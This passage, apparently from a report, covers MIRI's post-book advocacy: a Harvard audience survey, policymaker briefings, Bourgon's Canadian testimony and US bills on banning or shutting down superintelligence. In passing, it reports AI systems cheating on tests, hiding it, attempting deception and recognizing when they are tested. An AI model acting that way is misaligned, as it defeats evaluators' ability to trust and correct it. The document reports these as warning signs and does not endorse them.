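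The employee's reply was candid, but it did not explain what made the book a success, and MIRI's official position in the same appeal was that nobody could yet be confident about the book's effects. There is a good case for funding long shots when the stakes are this high, but a donor who funds many of them still needs a way to recognize which ones succeed.

### The Harvard survey

In 2026, a small study provided the before-and-after evidence that the launch had lacked. On March 11, Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions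 for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

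Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average increase was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that systems trained on human data might be easier to align. This explanation is little more than a guess, since only two experts changed their estimates.

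The result for newcomers is encouraging for MIRI because they are the audience for most of its material. The surveys were also close enough together that news about AI is unlikely to have caused the change, as it could in a comparison over months. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not contact people later to find out whether the change lasted.

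MIRI's newsletter cited the survey in reporting that the talk had "made waves", and added that a clip of the talk had gone viral on TikTok. Kestin and Soares had not asked respondents whether they supported a halt, which was the conclusion MIRI wanted them to reach. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares did argue for a halt that evening, and that he complained that many people take the book's title to mean humanity is doomed, overlooking the "If" at the start.

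## Briefing policymakers

Policymakers were the main audience in Duleba's 2024 plan, but MIRI had earlier been unsure whether to approach them itself. In an online discussion of its 2023 leadership change, a staff member wrote that talking policy with officials was pretty far outside MIRI's expertise, and doubted that it should be an important focus compared with reaching the broad public. A few people at MIRI were already talking to officials they knew and planning with groups that specialized in policy, which the staff member expected to continue.

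MIRI's status as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code also restricts how much it can spend on lobbying, and the time of salaried staff counts as spending. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, for example by urging a senator to vote for a particular bill. Warning the senator that AI could kill everyone does not normally count. One reader suggested setting up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying. MIRI preferred to give technical advice to allies such as the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group.

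Two years later MIRI was doing much more of this work itself. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that most of its contact with policymakers and national security professionals had gone through Bourgon, Soares and the Technical Governance Team, which researches how governments could agree on, monitor and enforce a halt. They concentrated on the US federal government. The governance team also answered official requests for comment and joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Scher spoke about verification to a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general. MIRI did not say how many meetings they held.

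The communications team wrote material for officials but left most of the delivery to others. In 2024 a reader asked how MIRI would get this material read and find out what confused its audience. A team member answered that MIRI was recruiting test readers from the relevant groups, but declined to say more.

### Two versions of the short briefing

One piece of this material is public in two versions. The print version, dated September 2024, is a short document that argues that the danger of ASI makes an off switch necessary (MIRI, 2024). Readers had to look up its 25 endnotes online. A later, undated web version, MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, keeps the outline but changes several of the claims. Neither version names its intended audience.

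The most useful change in the web version is that it gives a reason for MIRI's prediction that sufficiently intelligent AI would develop lasting goals of its own. In the print version, MIRI wrote that the computer science behind this would not fit into a paragraph and told readers to "inquire further if interested", so an adviser with only that version would have had to take the prediction on trust or write to MIRI. The web version gives a reason in one sentence, a short form of the argument about obstacles in *The Problem*.

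MIRI also dropped its forecast that an ASI's goals would be "hollow and lifeless in the end". The web version claims only that developers seem far from able to choose an ASI's goals. This claim is easier to defend because it concerns what engineers can do now. It is also enough for the argument, because an ASI with goals nobody chose would be dangerous even if those goals were rich and interesting.

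MIRI's timeline is a little more definite on the web than in print. In print, MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out ASI within a year or two and would have been surprised if it was several decades away. On the web, MIRI would not be surprised if ASI took two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Elsewhere, MIRI added hedges. It had written that delaying ASI required a worldwide ban, and now writes that delaying ASI "likely requires" one. It had described the off switch as groundwork for an eventual ban, and now describes it as a way to enforce restrictions on AI, which an official who opposes a ban could more easily support.

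MIRI did not tone down the conclusion. Both versions call ASI "a global suicide bomb" and contain the sentence that became the book's title. The edits suggest that a briefing can drop its weakest claims and stay just as frank.

### The dispute over candor

People who feared AI disagreed about how frank to be with officials. In *A case for courage*, which MIRI published in mid-2025, Soares urged people working in AI policy to say what they actually believed. He thought many of them worried mainly about superintelligence but talked to officials about something that sounded more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of an idea and then treat it as shameful. A speaker could be frank without being rude, he thought, by telling a senator that they did not have to agree and offering to work together wherever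 their interests overlapped.

Soares's main example was a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI would begin to improve itself and that the resulting superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He thought this could start in as little as three years. Soares was not free to share all the details of such dinners.

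The story is good evidence that advocates underestimate some officials, but it does little to show that bluntness persuades them, because this official held his view before anyone at the table had been blunt. In the comments on the MIRI essay, Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, similarly thought the dinner showed which concerns go over well but offered little evidence about how to express them. He agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but found it annoying when people treated a contentious claim as obvious. He preferred to state his concerns plainly while signaling which of them a listener might reasonably doubt. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend that something was obvious.

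In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an entry in the book's online supplement, Soares gave two reasons for raising extinction that depend less on how officials react. Measures against AI-assisted terrorism would mostly not stop a company from building ASI, so an official who hears only about terrorism will look for the wrong solution. There may also be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to extinction. These are better arguments than the dinner, but they assume that officials who hear the whole case will keep listening.

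MIRI had already learned that readers can react to plain wording in unexpected ways. In the 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A MIRI staff member who helped edit the article later called the phrasing a mistake, because the editors had not foreseen how people would take it.

#### What the failure of SB 1047 showed

Soares thought SB 1047 had suffered from being too modest, while the friend who had helped draft it thought it was still slightly too controversial. California's legislature had weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. Soares pointed to Senator Ted Cruz's warning that AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance's that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Both politicians were treating AI as an ordinary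 young industry, so Soares thought the bill's backers had never conveyed the danger of extinction.

Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He could not see who would have switched to supporting it, least of all the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill openly about extinction, not the same one with a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether such a bill would have passed. He remembered telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation, though he admitted this could be hindsight.

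That concession narrows the disagreement a lot. The friend may have been right about how to get a bill signed in 2024 and Soares about how to teach politicians what the bill was for, but one vetoed bill is not enough evidence to settle either question.

Shlegeris also doubted that blunt advocates had done much to change minds in Washington. He thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before OpenAI announced its o3 model and before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in early 2025. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek. But he thought that reports of AI systems cheating and hiding it had mattered at least as much as new capabilities, and that the people who had shown members of Congress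 such reports deserved some of the credit.

Much of what both men had seen fits either account. For example, Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, rather dismissively, how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. When Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends found these remarks discouraging, but Soares was encouraged that Cruz and Vance were at least discussing the real danger. The warmer reception in 2025 is just as ambiguous, because advocates became blunter while AI was improving. A fair test would give similar officials different pitches at the same time, but neither side described such a test.

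Another commenter argued that someone less pessimistic than MIRI, who puts the risk at about 25%, may think a badly designed halt would make matters worse. That person could not honestly tell an official that AI development should just stop. The commenter compared doing so to Iranian leftists' confident calls to end the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. If everyone who fears AI followed Soares's advice, officials would therefore hear different messages, only some of which would support a halt.

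### Bourgon's testimony in Canada

On November 26, 2025, Bourgon presented MIRI's case to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. The committee's transcript, *Evidence* (2025), is a rare public example of how MIRI talks to legislators.

The committee's study was the idea of Luc Thériault, a member of the Bloc Québécois. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, when he proposed it in September he quoted the one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which leading scientists and AI executives called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. At the hearing he said that reading the scientists' warning "blew me away". He had also read MIRI's proposal for an off switch and asked Bourgon to explain it, but he credited the scientists for the study itself.

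Bourgon had five minutes for his opening statement. He acknowledged that disinformation, surveillance and job losses were real problems but focused on ASI, which he said the leading companies were openly trying to build. He said that continuing the race with anything like today's techniques would by default mean losing control, "likely resulting in human extinction". He briefly explained that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, then listed early signs of trouble: AI systems had cheated on tests, shown signs of attempted deception and begun to recognize when they were being tested. As authorities, he cited Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Canadians who helped to found modern AI, and the company heads who had signed the 2023 statement.

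Bourgon then asked policymakers to say publicly that top experts consider the race to superintelligence far too dangerous. He also asked that Canada start a global conversation about averting it, and suggested that the House call the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath. He did not ask for a Canadian ban, and he reassured the members that people could keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for discovering drugs.

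These requests are small compared with a warning of extinction, and Soares had criticized SB 1047 for a similar mismatch. But Bourgon told the committee exactly what he feared and explained that Canada could not stop the race alone. It seems reasonable to ask a country with few of the leading AI companies to speak up first.

Bourgon was less direct when Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked whether preventing the worst case would require a moratorium on development until robust rules were in place. He said that governments should regulate most current uses of AI like other new technologies. For the most advanced systems, he said, one party slowing down would not stop anyone else, so the best chance was an agreement with international partners on "which frontiers we aren't going to push". His answer was consistent with MIRI's call for a worldwide ban, but he never said yes or no, and a member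 who had not read MIRI's briefing could have missed that MIRI wants one.

The other witness, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, argued for going slowly. Canada already had laws on copyright, liability and personal data that applied to AI, and he wanted legislators to look for gaps in them before adding more. The European Union was already proposing to delay parts of the AI Act it had passed. He also argued that heavy rules would fall hardest on small businesses, such as a gym in rural Quebec that wants to use AI to give members feedback on their movements. Most of this is compatible with Bourgon's testimony, because Guilmain was talking about the AI that businesses use today.

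One of Guilmain's objections did apply to MIRI. He said he could not define superintelligence, and questioned whether legislators should put a moratorium on something they could not define. The draft international agreement that MIRI's governance researchers published that month avoids part of this problem by regulating things that inspectors can measure. Governments would enforce its limits on training by tracking specialized chips and checking what their owners do with them. The agreement would also ban research that could let developers do more with the computing power they still have, such as work on better training methods, and research that would make the agreement difficult to verify. This ban is harder to define, since the same research can serve many purposes. The draft grew out of a treaty that MIRI had posted on the book's website at its launch. MIRI conceded that it was only starting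 on practical details, such as which laws would require chip monitoring, and wanted to give politicians proposals that were ready to use.

The committee made slow progress. Thériault's motion had asked it to hear Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, at its first meeting, but by the end of Bourgon's appearance the committee had contacted him eight or nine times without settling a date. He appeared on February 5, 2026 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). In April, the chair complained that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping the committee from the subject (The Wire Report, *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee*, 2026). The committee does not appear to have published any findings by early December. By then, Legree's *MPs consider creating House committee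 on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (2026) had found interest across parties in a permanent committee on AI, because studies of the technology were taking up so much of members' time.

### What American legislators did

When Soares wrote *A case for courage*, several members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public. That changed in January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy at a congressional hearing. In late February he announced a bill to keep AI controllable and mentioned the book in his announcement. MIRI welcomed this in its newsletter but repeated that the world needed international coordination.

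Sherman wanted research on monitoring and controlling AI rather than a halt. A statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, describes a bill to fund research on a system that would monitor AI for self-awareness, ambition and a survival instinct. The speaker is almost certainly Sherman. In June, Sherman (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that Congress declare its support for government research with the AI companies on controlling such traits. MIRI calls for a halt because it believes this kind of research will not succeed in time.

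The statement also slightly misrepresents the book's argument by presenting Yudkowsky and Soares as warning about what AI will do if it becomes self-aware. Their argument does not depend on self-awareness, or on the survival instinct that the small box would watch for. Sherman had clearly taken the alarm seriously, but Duleba's plan depended on legislators understanding the danger. A legislator who looks for self-awareness may feel safe when a system shows none.

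Senator Bernie Sanders came much closer to MIRI's position. By March 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed him on superintelligence, and he had released a nine-minute video of the meeting. A two-minute excerpt went viral. On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere (the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

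The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before release. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The definition would be difficult to apply to a system nobody has built yet, so the pause is the more practical part. The ban is stricter than MIRI's request in one way, because MIRI wants a halt only until developers can proceed safely.

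Sanders thought enough of the briefing to publish the video, so it probably had some influence on him. How much is unclear, because other researchers took part and by September some industry leaders were also asking Congress for limits. Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released a model called Astra.

A House bill from July resembles MIRI's proposed off switch. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a proposal by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to comply. MIRI's version would also track chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. No public evidence connects the bill to MIRI. Its sponsors unveiled it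 days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident, which may explain the timing better than any briefing.

As of early December 2026, no national government appears to have backed a worldwide halt. MIRI's draft agreement would require the United States to lead one, but President Trump was resisting calls for greater AI oversight when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.
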